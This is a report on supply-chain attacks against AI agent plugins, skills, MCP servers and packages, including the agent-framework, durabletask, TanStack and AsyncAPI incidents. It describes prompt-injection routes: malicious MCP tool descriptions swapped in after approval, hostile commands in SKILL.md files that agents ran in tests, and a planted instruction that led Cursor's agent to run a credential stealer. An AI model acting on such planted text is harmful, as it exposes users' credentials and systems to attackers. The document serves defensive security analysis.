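# Software supply-chain attacks on AI agent plugins and dependencies: prevention versus detection

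## What an AI agent loads, and the checks meant to protect it

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands, sending email and calling other services. Most people add parts to their agent, many of them written by strangers. An agent component is anything third-party that an agent loads, such as a skill, a plugin, a tool server, an editor extension or an ordinary software package. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker gets malicious code or text into a component the victim is going to install anyway, rather than breaking into the victim's computer directly.

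Such attacks have for years hit npm and PyPI, the public registries from which programmers download JavaScript and Python packages. Both registries have added checks meant to stop a bad release before anyone installs it. Agents depend on the same checks, but they also load other kinds of content, including prose.

### From installation to use

A plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a bundle of components that a developer installs from a catalogue called a marketplace. Anthropic's *Discover plugins* explains that the install command first opens a pane that can list what the plugin will add: skills, commands, helper agents, tool servers, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments such as the start of a session. For a plugin from a local or custom marketplace, the pane may show only a note that the components will be discovered at installation. Once the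 developer agrees, Claude Code installs the plugin and any other plugins it declares as dependencies. OpenAI's Codex organizes these parts differently, with plugins and skills side by side in one settings pane, according to *@skills* (2026).

A skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, that tells the agent how to do a task. For *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues collected every skill on ClawHub, the largest public skill registry, in March 2026. Of the 48,682 skills, written by 17,130 authors, 44.3% contained executable code and the rest contained only text. If a skill has a script, the agent composes the command, which runs on the user's machine with the user's privileges, and the output is added to the text the model is working from.

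An MCP server is a program that gives an agent tools, such as searching a database or sending email, through the Model Context Protocol, a common format that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The server lists each tool with a name and a description in ordinary language, which the model reads to choose among tools. Skills and MCP servers are both nearly standard now. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agents and found that nine support skills and eight support MCP.

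Skill scripts and MCP servers depend on ordinary packages, which in turn depend on others that the developer never chose. Skill authors seem to pay little attention to these dependencies. Among the ClawHub skills whose dependencies Li and colleagues could resolve, 49.6% relied on a version with a publicly known vulnerability, and in 78.3% of those skills the vulnerability was already public on the day the skill was published. An agent could reach the flaws in only 3.0% of the affected skills, so the figures are better evidence of neglect than of danger.

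Attackers can also get in through the developer's code editor. Claude Code runs as an extension in the editor VS Code, alongside other publishers' extensions that have access to the same files. Many agents also read instruction files, with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, from the repository, the shared folder of a project's code, without anyone installing them. OpenCode, one of the eleven agents in *Harness Engineering*, picks up more instruction files from subfolders as it reads the code there, and it can fetch instructions from a web address. A repository may also contain a settings file that names MCP servers, though Claude Code normally asks before connecting to them.

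The developer approves most of these components once, at installation. The components go on changing afterwards.

| Component | Who can change it | When the change reaches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Package or dependency | Its maintainers, and anyone who obtains the right to publish under its name | At the next install or update |
| Skill | Its author, or the author of the plugin that contains it | At the next update; the agent then reads the new text whenever it uses the skill |
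| Plugin | Its author | After a session starts, if the marketplace has automatic updates on; otherwise when the user updates |
| MCP server | Whoever publishes its code or operates it | At the next update for a local server; at any time for a remote one |
| Editor extension | Its publisher | When the editor updates it, which VS Code does automatically by default |
| Repository instructions and settings | Anyone whose change the project accepts | When the developer next fetches the code |

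Claude Code's defaults are fairly cautious. It updates plugins automatically from most official marketplaces but not from third-party ones. Changes to MCP servers are harder to control. The US National Security Agency warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that a server the user has already approved can often gain new abilities or new access to data without a new request for consent. The agency cites a demonstration in which a server showed a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it with a malicious one after its second use.

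### Why a bad component does more harm in an agent

Any program a developer runs can read the developer's files, so malicious packages were dangerous long before agents existed. Kapner (2026) writes in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* that installing a plugin also gives third-party code full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. Kapner adds that most developers install plugins without reading any of the source code.

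To be useful, an agent also needs live connections to mail, code repositories and company databases, and users tend to grant this access broadly. In an example from the NSA, a user gives the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting service, blanket access, so a malicious tool could read private repositories and write what it found into public ones.

The agent also acts without asking. Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode. In this mode, according to Anthropic's security documentation, a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. OpenCode allows nearly everything inside the project folder by default, and Pi, a smaller agent, runs its built-in tools unconditionally. This is reasonable, because people who must approve every command soon approve them all without looking, but it means that often no person is watching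 when the agent issues an odd command.

Text alone can do damage when an AI agent loads it. A software library does nothing until a program calls it, but *SkillGate* (2026) points out that a skill file shapes the agent's behaviour as soon as it enters the context, the text the model is working from. Conventional scanners look for malicious code rather than harmful instructions. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model also takes in tool descriptions as trusted context, so a hostile description can steer it.

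Li and colleagues found 6.6 to 22.8 times as many risky installation commands in SKILL.md files as in the skills' installer scripts. The installers do not run automatically, but an agent may well carry out a command it reads in the instructions. They also ran 200 skills with known or suspected flaws under a live agent and planted hostile instructions in outside content that the agent had to process. The agent executed the planted payload in 48.5% of cases, almost always in its own command shell before the skill had started. The skills in this test came from honest authors, so the result shows how readily an agent acts on text from strangers and is not an infection rate for malicious skills.

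Some agent developers try to limit this. OpenHands marks text from a repository as untrusted before the model reads it, and Hermes refuses any instruction file that matches known patterns of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in content). But Pi's developers consider it impossible to protect against injection through such files, and tell their users so.

### What each check proves

Most of the preventive checks concern who sent a release and where it came from. Only code review and scanning examine its contents.

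In code signing, a software maker signs a file with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code is safe or that the signer was the key's rightful owner. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) notes that a maintainer's signature also provides no verifiable link between a package and its source code.

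A publishing token is a secret that lets anyone who has it upload new releases of a package. An accepted upload proves only that the uploader had the token. Tokens can last for a long time in the build pipeline (the automated jobs that test, build and publish a project's releases), and they sometimes leak into its logs.

Trusted publishing replaces the stored secret with a short-lived identity token. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and build job may publish. When that job runs, its host issues the token, and the registry accepts the upload if the token matches. A match proves that the upload used the job's identity, but not that the job was running only the maintainer's code. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) promised credentials that "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". In May 2026 attackers took such a credential from a running job's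 memory and used it to publish malicious versions of the TanStack JavaScript libraries, as SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) recounts.

Turning on trusted publishing in npm does not by itself disable an old token, because the older publishing methods still work alongside it (npm, *Trusted publishers*). Since September 2026, a package can also have several registered jobs, any one of which can authorise a release (GitHub, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). GitHub, which runs npm, recommends limiting all of them to staged publishing, which became generally available in May 2026 (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). With staged publishing, an upload waits in a queue until someone with a maintainer's account and second login factor approves it, so a hijacked job can fill the queue but cannot release anything.

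A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source repository and build job produced a release. PyPI supports two types. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, a publish attestation identifies the trusted publisher that uploaded the file, while SLSA provenance links the file to its source code and build system. SLSA is an industry framework for the integrity of software builds. Maintainers don't have to guard a signing key for either type. The build job creates a new key pair and presents its identity token to a certificate authority, which certifies that the key belongs to that job. The job then signs the attestation, after which the private key can be discarded, and a public log records the signing.

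PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that an attestation shows a package's origin but "not whether you should trust it", and npm's *Generating provenance statements* says provenance does not guarantee that a package is free of malicious code. Provenance still helps catch impostors, because a user's tools can detect when a project's releases suddenly come from a different repository or arrive without an attestation. But if an attacker compromises the genuine build job, the malicious package will carry an accurate attestation.

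In code review, a person reads a change before the project accepts it. The review record proves that a particular account approved a particular change, but not that the reviewer understood it. The record also covers only the source code, whereas users install the package built from it. Somebody has to check review records and provenance together to confirm that the package matches the reviewed source, as SLSA recommends.

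Scanning before installation is the newest of these checks for agent components. Bhardwaj's *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (February 2026) reported that the marketplace for OpenClaw, the agent that ClawHub serves, required neither formal review nor signing. ClawHub now labels skills as clean or suspicious and rejects those it finds malicious, according to *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026). npm now automatically scans every new release before publishing it. The scan typically takes about five minutes, after which the registry publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it (GitHub, *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, 2026). A clean result shows only that the scanner detected nothing malicious. Cisco warns users of its own skill scanner that "no findings does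 not mean no risk" (quoted in Bhardwaj, 2026).

### Detection and containment

Once a component is running, there are two further defences, which people often confuse. Runtime detection monitors what the component does and raises an alert on suspicious behaviour. Containment limits what the component can reach, for instance with a sandbox (a closed-off environment) or a list of permitted network addresses. Containment blocks a connection to an unknown server even if nobody is watching, whereas detection only reports it.

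GitHub is adding both detection and containment to its build service. For detection, a preview feature logs all outgoing network traffic from build jobs so that customers can spot stolen credentials leaving. For containment, GitHub plans to block such traffic by policy. The NSA likewise recommends sandboxing MCP tools and logging their use as separate measures. Some products combine detection and containment. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, uses a model to judge an action and stops the action if the verdict is bad.

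An alert comes only after the suspicious act, and a password stolen in that act remains usable until its owner replaces it. Containment blocks only what its rules forbid. Codex on Linux can make the disk read-only outside chosen folders and cut off the network. That is a strong barrier for a program that only edits code, but an email tool needs network access to send email. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands is optional, so it protects only users who turn it on.

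Prevention and detection overlap more than their definitions suggest. GitHub's update tool Dependabot now waits three days before it proposes a new release, which gives others time to report a problem. The delay can prevent an attack on one user, but it relies on someone else detecting the attack first.

### How prevention fails

Prevention can fail when an attacker steals a signing key, a publishing token or the use of a trusted build job, because identity checks then pass on a real identity. It can also fail when attackers break into a vendor whose product people already trust, and the malicious release arrives through the normal update channel. Or an author can publish malicious content from a genuine account and review can miss it, in which case checking the signature doesn't help because the signature is valid. Real incidents can combine these failures, as when a break-in at a vendor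 begins with a stolen token.

To compare incidents, a defender needs to know, for each one, which check the component passed, who noticed the problem, what signal revealed it, how long that took, and what the victims had lost by then. The defender can measure the time from the release or from the first installation. The choice matters because a malicious package that the registry removes before anyone downloads it has harmed no users.

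## Unauthorised releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Python developers install it from PyPI as agent-framework, a meta-package that contains little code and mainly installs the framework's other packages. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two unauthorised releases of agent-framework that stole passwords and access keys. By the start of December, Microsoft had not explained how the attacker was able to publish under its name.

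### Less than an hour on PyPI

*Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, which Read (2026) wrote for the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the first malicious release, 1.26.1, appeared at 20:35 UTC and the second, 1.26.2, at 21:08. According to Read, both were gone by 21:30. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts their removal at about 21:20.

The package averages about 190,000 downloads a month, which is roughly 200 in a window of that length. Probably fewer people than that received a malicious version, because projects that pin their dependencies (specify an exact version) would have kept getting the old one.

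Endor Labs, which sells malware detection for packages, reports in *agent-framework compromised* that it flagged each release within three minutes of publication. Version 1.26.1 still seems to have stayed on PyPI for about half an hour. A security company can warn its own customers at once, but everyone else has to wait for the registry to act.

The malicious releases could steal credentials even if the victim never used the framework. When Python starts, it reads any files ending in .pth in its folder of installed packages. These files normally tell Python where to find modules, but they can also contain commands, which Python runs. Each malicious release added such a file to the folder, so the credential stealer started whenever Python did. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* lists everyday triggers, such as running Python's package installer, starting a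 test suite or opening an editor that checks Python code. The malicious releases still depended on the genuine version 1.26.0 of the framework's core, so applications kept working, without errors that might have revealed the theft.

A bad dependency that runs at start-up does its damage even if the application never calls it, so the usual question of whether it is called is the wrong one.

The stealer mainly sought credentials for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Azure DevOps, its build service. It searched environment variables, up to 60 credential files and the settings that up to 300 other running programs held in memory. It also requested Azure access tokens for a dozen services, including storage and the vault where customers keep secrets. Version 1.26.2 also targeted GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. If a build job had permission to request an identity token, the stealer requested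 one, as any code running in the job can. If the customer's Azure account trusted that job, the attacker could then exchange the token for access.

Aikido expects build jobs to have been affected most, since they often install fresh copies of packages and hold powerful credentials. KBY Technologies reports that the security company JFrog found the stealer's token request to Azure DevOps was malformed and would have failed, although a job's existing access token could still leak through its environment variables.

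The attackers collected the results in an inbox at webhook.site, a free service that lets developers inspect web requests. A free inbox accepts at most 100 requests and expires after seven days. The stealer had no second destination and did not retry after a failure. Read confirmed that the attackers were on the free tier and that the inbox captured at most 50 requests. The number of victims may be lower, because the stealer sent one request each time it ran and could run several times on the same machine. But one request from a build server can contain working keys to a company's whole cloud account. The low count was also partly due to the attackers' choice of inbox, and defenders cannot rely on attackers choosing one so limited.

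### Signs that the releases bypassed the build

When Microsoft publishes a genuine version of agent-framework, it adds a tag to the GitHub repository to mark that version's source code, and uploads a source archive and a wheel (the ready-to-install form of a package) to PyPI. PyPI's *agent-framework* page shows both files for version 1.19.0. Microsoft releases the core package, agent-framework-core, at the same time and under the same version number.

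Version 1.26.1 was published only as a wheel, with no tag, source archive or matching core package, and the repository's main branch did not contain the malicious code. Read takes this to indicate that someone built the release outside the normal process and uploaded it directly to PyPI. That is reasonable, because a hijacked release job would probably have produced at least some of the missing pieces. How the attacker got permission to upload is still unclear, and a stolen publishing token or a maintainer's compromised PyPI account would fit the evidence equally well.

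Microsoft's most recent statement, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026), confirmed on 25 November that both uploads were unauthorised and that the malicious code was in the packages rather than the repository, but gave no cause. Microsoft had also taken the repository offline and said it would stay offline "until we can confidently determine it is safe to re-enable". Keeping the repository closed when its code was clean suggests that Microsoft had not yet ruled out an intruder with access to it. The Register, a technology news site, had suggested that an administrator account in Microsoft's GitHub organisation was compromised, but KBY Technologies notes that nobody else has confirmed this. On 1 December, Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) still reported no reopening date.

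### Whether a provenance rule would have refused them

PyPI's attestations come from trusted publishing (Trail of Bits, *Attestations*, 2024), so someone who uploads a file directly with a stolen token cannot produce an attestation from Microsoft's build job. If the attacker uploaded both malicious releases directly, a user who refused every package without such an attestation would have refused them.

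The same user would also have refused genuine releases. PyPI lists a January 2026 pre-release of agent-framework as uploaded without trusted publishing, and PyPI's *agent-framework-core* lists version 1.9.0 of the core package the same way. Anyone who wanted the framework would have had to exempt it from the rule, and the exemption would have let the malicious releases through. A milder rule, which raises an alarm only when a project's attestations disappear, is useless for a project that never had any. Either rule would have worked if Microsoft had switched to trusted publishing before November, so the protection depended on the publisher as much as on the user.

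Provenance helps only against an attacker who can't publish through the project's own build process. Microsoft (2026) found that in another 2026 attack, on the AsyncAPI JavaScript packages, genuine release jobs published the malicious versions with valid provenance.

Users could also have taken simpler precautions without Microsoft's help. According to Taylor, the people at risk were those who installed or upgraded without pinning a version, ran a build without a pin or a lockfile (a saved list of exact versions), or merged an automatic update. Waiting a day before installing new releases would also have kept out both versions, because PyPI had stopped offering them within an hour of the first upload. Comparing new PyPI releases with the tags on GitHub would have flagged 1.26.1 immediately, though a matching tag doesn't prove that a release is safe, because an attacker who controls the repository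 can add one.

### The durabletask attacks in May and June

Microsoft had a similar incident six months earlier. On 19 May 2026, an attacker uploaded three malicious versions of its durabletask package to PyPI within 35 minutes. The package, a Python toolkit for long-running jobs on Azure, has more than 400,000 downloads a month. *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that none of the three versions had a tag or a build run on GitHub. Read has found no link between this attack and the one in November.

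SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* concludes that the attacker had stolen a PyPI token. The project's release job published with a long-lived one, which Microsoft stored as a GitHub secret. How the attacker got the token is less certain. SafeDep saw no sign of a break-in at the repository, where the last code change was 25 days old, but Wiz observed attacker activity there about an hour before the first upload, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft DurableTask Python Package Hit by TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack*. If Wiz is right, the attacker may have taken the token from the repository's secrets.

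Kurmi argues that trusted publishing would have prevented the direct uploads, though only if Microsoft had also deleted the old token.

The durabletask stealer was much more capable than the one in November. It ran on Linux when a program imported the package, and it searched cloud accounts, password managers and the settings of more than 90 developer tools, including the AI applications Claude Desktop and Cursor. It had three ways to send out what it found, and it could copy itself to other machines in the victim's cloud. In a test run by Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, the stealer went from import to theft in under four seconds, too fast for anyone to read an alert and respond. StepSecurity sells a tool that blocks outgoing connections from build jobs, and the company had switched the blocking off to watch the attack.

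The two PyPI attacks ran on similar clocks, although the durabletask releases took about twice as long to disappear.

| Minutes after the first malicious upload | durabletask, 19 May | agent-framework, 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | | Endor Labs has flagged the first release |
| 28 | Amazon's security service publishes an advisory | |
| 30 | Attacker uploads a second version | |
| 33 | | Attacker uploads a second version |
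| 35 | Attacker uploads a third version | |
| 38 | | The first version is gone and the second is the latest release |
| 45 to 55 | | Both versions are gone |
| 95 | A user reports the compromise on GitHub | |
| 105 | Microsoft confirms the removal | |

On 5 June, 17 days after the PyPI attack, an attacker pushed a malicious change to another Microsoft repository, Azure/durabletask, this time without touching a package registry. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, traced the change to the contributor account behind the May attack and tied both attacks to a wider campaign of self-spreading malware. The change added a credential stealer and four small files to make a developer's tools run it. Two were settings files that would run the stealer when a session of Claude Code or Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, began in the folder. A third would make the editor VS Code run it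 when someone opened the folder. The fourth was a plain-language instruction to the agent in the editor Cursor, which presented the stealer as a necessary part of setting up the project.

A developer could download this repository safely, but opening it in one of these tools was unsafe. No one installed a package, so a waiting period or provenance rule at the registry would not have applied. A human reviewer would have had a good chance of catching the change, because its description mentioned an edit to the source code, but it edited none and added a 4.6-megabyte file with all its code on a single line. Kurmi recommends that projects require a review for every change and forbid direct pushes to the main branch.

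Hours later, 73 Microsoft repositories went offline within 105 seconds. Kurmi attributes this to GitHub's automated abuse detection, but 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut the repositories down itself while it investigated. The shutdown stopped people from downloading the malicious files, but it also removed a component that many projects used to deploy to Azure. More than 20 developers soon reported broken builds.

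### Removing a release and revoking access

Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, blames the June attack on someone forgetting to change compromised credentials. Kurmi considers this only one possibility. The same contributor might have opened a poisoned repository and been infected again, which would have given the attacker fresh tokens. Or the attacker might have used another contributor's token and forged the author's name on the change. GitHub blocked the first contributor's personal copy of a related repository in the same sweep, which makes forgery somewhat less likely. If the contributor was reinfected, Microsoft could have replaced every credential correctly in May and still lost the new ones.

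Removing a release from a registry deletes the file but leaves the token or account that uploaded it working. In the November attack, this problem played out within minutes. The security company OX Security was still studying 1.26.1 when PyPI's latest version went back to the clean 1.26.0, and the attacker then uploaded 1.26.2. KBY Technologies, which relays this account, considers it the most important detail of the incident. In May, too, the attacker uploaded two more versions of durabletask after Amazon published its advisory.

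If maintainers don't know which credential an attacker is using, as seems to be the case with agent-framework, the safe way to revoke the attacker's access is to replace everything that could be used to publish a release: all publishing tokens, the maintainers' passwords and login sessions, and the secrets in the repository. This takes longer than deleting a file, so the registry could refuse all new uploads to the project in the meantime. If PyPI had done this when 1.26.1 was removed, it would have stopped 1.26.2 regardless of which credential the attacker held.

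Taylor warns that copies of the malicious releases can survive in caches, container images and companies' internal mirrors of PyPI. Anyone who installed one should rebuild the affected machine from a clean image, replace every credential it could reach, and check cloud and build logs from 17 November onward for unfamiliar activity. Uninstalling the package instead is unsafe. JFrog found that the uninstaller starts Python, which runs the stealer again. The new credentials should therefore go only to the rebuilt machine.

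Speed matters because attackers can use one victim's credentials to start the next attack. Both stealers searched for the files where developers keep their npm and PyPI tokens, so a maintainer who installed a malicious release may have given the attacker the ability to publish other packages. Short-lived tokens limit this danger because they expire even if nobody revokes them, but they don't help when the attacker is already inside the build job, as in the TanStack attack.

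## TanStack releases that carried valid proof of origin

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm. TanStack used trusted publishing, so it stored no publishing token for the attacker to steal. npm accepted the uploads as coming from TanStack's own release job, and they carried provenance attestations that correctly named the repository and the job.

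### How the attacker reached the release job

The attack depended on three weaknesses in the build pipeline, and TanStack's *Postmortem* concludes that it would have failed without any one of them.

The first weakness was a build job that ran outsiders' code with the repository's own rights. TanStack used the job to measure how each pull request (a proposed change to the code) would affect the size of its libraries. GitHub can hold back a new contributor's jobs until a maintainer approves them, but TanStack's trigger, pull_request_target, skips that step. The attacker opened a pull request, and the job ran the malicious code in it. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (Filippo, 2025) traced five compromises to this trigger or a similar one, making such triggers tied for the most common root cause.

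The second weakness was a cache that the measuring job shared with the release job. The cache stored downloaded files so that later build jobs didn't have to fetch them again. TanStack had meant to give the measuring job read-only access, but GitHub's restriction did not cover the cache, and the malicious code left altered files there. The attacker then withdrew the changes from the pull request and closed it, so anyone who looked at it later would have seen no changes.

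Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated bug fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the altered files. The third weakness was that code running in the job could read the job's identity token. The attacker's code took the token from memory and used it to upload the malicious versions, bypassing the job's publishing step. Nobody had modified the release job's own instructions, as OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) notes, so a reviewer who read them would have found nothing wrong.

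All three weaknesses were already public knowledge. A researcher had described the cache problem in 2024, and the attacker copied the token-stealing script, including its attribution comment, from a March 2025 attack on a popular add-on for GitHub build jobs.

In June 2026, GitHub blocked much of this attack route. By default, its standard tool for fetching code into a build job no longer fetches outsiders' code in jobs started by the commonly exploited triggers. Jobs with untrusted triggers can also no longer write to the shared cache. TanStack removed the trigger from its pipeline and turned off its caches, according to heise's *After cyberattacks*.

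### The spread to AI packages

The malware ran as soon as someone installed an affected package. It collected cloud keys, SSH keys, and GitHub and npm tokens. It then looked up which other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. The wider attack involved more than 170 packages, according to SLSA.

The affected packages included software for building AI systems. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) lists the npm and PyPI packages that programs use to call models from the French company Mistral, as well as guardrails-ai, a Python library that checks language model output. A developer could therefore have put the malware into an agent without using anything from TanStack. The attack also did damage at OpenAI and at Grafana Labs, a monitoring-software company that describes its case in *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain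 ransom incident*.

The attacker took six minutes to publish the malicious TanStack versions, but people could still install them after that. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) therefore understates the exposure when it describes the victims as people who installed "in the wrong six-minute window". npm does not let a project withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so for nearly all of the 42 packages TanStack could only mark the bad versions as deprecated and ask npm to delete them. It asked npm at about 20:30 and began deprecating the versions at about 21:00. Deprecation displays a warning but doesn't prevent installation, and TanStack estimates that waiting for npm added hours to the exposure.

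### SLSA build levels 2 and 3

According to SLSA, the malicious packages carried valid attestations, but the build platform did not meet SLSA build level 3. Several reports had said the attestations were at that level, which would have been worrying because level 3 is supposed to protect a build against this kind of interference. npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2.

At level 2, the build runs on a hosted service, and users can verify that the provenance record came from that service. This check exposes an impostor package uploaded from elsewhere. But level 2 does not require the service to isolate builds from one another, so anyone who can influence a project's pipeline can compromise what it produces.

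Level 3 requires the build platform to guarantee isolation:

- One build cannot plant false entries in a cache that another build uses.
- A build cannot reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- A build cannot persist into a later build or alter its environment.

The TanStack attack violated all of these rules, and the SLSA project concludes that a level 3 platform would have stopped it. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but the conclusion follows from the rules. If the measuring job and the release job had not shared a cache, the attacker's files would not have reached the release job.

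Only the publisher can choose a level 3 builder, so TanStack's users could not have protected themselves this way. On GitHub, a project currently reaches level 3 by calling a shared build workflow instead of writing its own. Its developers then have less power to corrupt a build, but everyone must trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

No SLSA level establishes whether the code that ran was what the producer intended. The attestation records what the build platform observed. If an attacker has already put malicious code into the source, even a perfectly isolated platform will build it and issue an accurate attestation for the result. SLSA's levels also don't cover a project's choice of triggers and permissions, so they didn't address the unsafe job that let the TanStack attacker in.

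### Adding further checks to provenance

SLSA recommends several additional checks, and they would have had very different results against this attack.

Source attestations record who made a change to the repository, whether the project's rules required a review, and whether the change met those rules. A user or registry can refuse any package whose source lacks this record. The TanStack releases would probably have passed this check, because the release job started from a genuine change that a maintainer had merged. The malicious files came from the cache and were never in the main branch.

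A consumer policy is a set of rules that users apply to a package before accepting it, such as a requirement that it come from a particular repository and build job. The malicious TanStack releases would have passed such a policy too, because they came from the expected job. In October 2026, GitHub released a public preview of a package firewall that companies can place between their build jobs or coding agents and the public registries (GitHub, 2026). One of its checks looks for attestations that disappear, but it would not have caught the TanStack releases, which had attestations. The firewall can also impose a waiting period. A delay of a day or more would very likely have kept the malicious versions out, because researchers found them quickly.

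Independent rebuilding would have produced clean TanStack packages because it does not use the original project's cache. A rebuilder takes the public source code, builds the package on separate machines and offers the result from its own repository. If a build is reproducible (the same source always gives an identical file), the rebuilder can also expose tampering by comparing its result with the published package. However, many builds are not reproducible, and rebuilding requires someone to run a second build service for the packages.

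Few companies could perform all these checks for every dependency. SLSA therefore allows a trusted verifier to perform them once and sign a summary that others can check quickly. Users would then depend on the verifier's judgement about which checks matter, and a verifier that checked only build and source attestations would have approved the TanStack releases.

### The failed builds that published packages

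An outside researcher noticed the attack before anyone at TanStack did. At about 19:50 the researcher opened a public report on GitHub with a technical analysis and a first list of affected packages, and told npm's security team directly. TanStack puts the delay at about 20 minutes, but by its own timeline the report came about 29 minutes after the first batch of malicious versions and 24 minutes after the second.

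Automated scanning was faster. StepSecurity, which analyses new releases on the major registries, reports that its system flagged one of the TanStack packages within minutes of publication. It detected heavily disguised code, unexpected script files, an installation step that fetched code from outside npm, and text typical of credential theft. These signals do not depend on who published the package, so valid provenance did not hide them.

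TanStack had a simpler clue in its own records. The malware happened to break the project's tests, so both release runs failed and GitHub skipped the publishing step in each. Packages appeared on npm anyway, the first batch at 19:20:39, eight seconds before GitHub recorded the run as failed. A failed run should not produce a release, so comparing npm's publishing times with TanStack's build outcomes would have revealed the attack almost at once.

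Standard provenance verifiers do not check whether the build succeeded. SLSA recommends that projects set up an alert for releases from failed builds and estimates that this could have shortened the exposure by hours. That estimate seems too high, because outsiders reported the attack within half an hour and much of the remaining delay came from waiting for npm to delete the files. An automatic response might have achieved more. If TanStack had been able to suspend its own right to publish as soon as the first run failed, it could have blocked the second batch, which arrived five and a half minutes later, though the first batch would still have been on npm.

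The quick detection was also lucky. TanStack acknowledges that the attack could have gone unnoticed for hours longer if the attacker had not broken the tests, a point InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* also makes. A more reliable check would compare every new version on npm with the releases the maintainers intended to make, whether or not the build succeeded. TanStack says it needs to monitor its own publishing and plans to work with outside security companies to do so.

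### Later attacks through genuine release jobs

On 1 June 2026, an attacker published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the attacker had compromised a maintainer's account and used it to add a counterfeit release job on short-lived side branches of the repository. npm accepted the uploads, and the packages carried valid provenance. The rules protecting the main branch did not prevent the attack because the attacker never changed that branch.

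A trusted-publishing configuration for a GitHub project does not specify a branch, according to GitHub's list of settings. But the provenance record includes the branch, so a user who accepted only releases built from the main branch should have been able to refuse the Red Hat packages. This rule is more useful than checking that an attestation exists, but the TanStack releases would have satisfied it.

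AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing message-based software, was attacked in a similar way on 14 July. Microsoft reports that an attacker published five malicious versions of four AsyncAPI packages in about 90 minutes. The entry point was again a job that ran code from pull requests with the repository's own rights, this time to preview documentation changes. Later that morning, the attacker pushed malicious changes to the project's repositories through the automated account asyncapi-bot, and the normal release jobs built and published them.

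Microsoft says in its overview that the documentation job exposed the bot's access token. It is less certain in its more detailed account, where it could tell from the logs that the job processed the malicious code before the bot's account became active, but not how the attacker got the token.

AsyncAPI had been warned before it was attacked. On 29 April, almost two weeks before the TanStack attack, someone ran a demonstration to test whether outsiders could run code in the project's documentation job. On 17 May, someone proposed a fix that would keep untrusted code away from the project's secrets, but it was still under review when the attack came eight weeks later. It is unclear why GitHub's safer default from June did not block the malicious pull request. The project may have pinned its build tools to an exact older version, a common security precaution that also keeps out improvements.

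This time the malicious code was in the source itself, which reverses the verdict on several of SLSA's checks.

| Check | TanStack, May | AsyncAPI, July |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance from the expected repository and job | Would have let it through | Would have let it through |
| Isolated builds (level 3) | Would have stopped it | Would have let it through |
| Source attestations that require a review | Would probably have let it through | Would probably have stopped it, unless the project exempted its bot |
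| Independent rebuilding | Would have stopped it | Would have let it through, because the rebuilt package would contain the same malware |
| Alert on releases from failed builds | Would have raised an alert | Would probably have stayed silent, because the release jobs published normally |

Precautions at installation also gave uneven protection. The TanStack malware ran through an installation script, and npm version 12 disables such scripts by default. The AsyncAPI malware ran when a program imported the package, so disabling installation scripts did not stop it. It installed itself permanently on the victim's machine and waited for commands, although its credential-stealing functions were switched off in this version. Microsoft saw the first download by a third party's build 19 minutes after the most widely used of the malicious versions appeared.

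Two more cases followed. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of a code-generation package that appeared in August, all with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another such package in September.

### The npm naming flaw

In all these attacks, the attacker first had to get into a project's account or pipeline. In October 2026, researchers at Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in npm that removed that requirement for more than 1,500 packages.

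When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm recorded the GitHub repository by its name (owner/repository). GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number, which stays the same after a rename or transfer, and includes it in the identity token. npm did not check this number until the repository had published its first release. If a maintainer set up trusted publishing but never used it, and later renamed or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. Anyone who registered it could then publish new versions of the package with valid provenance.

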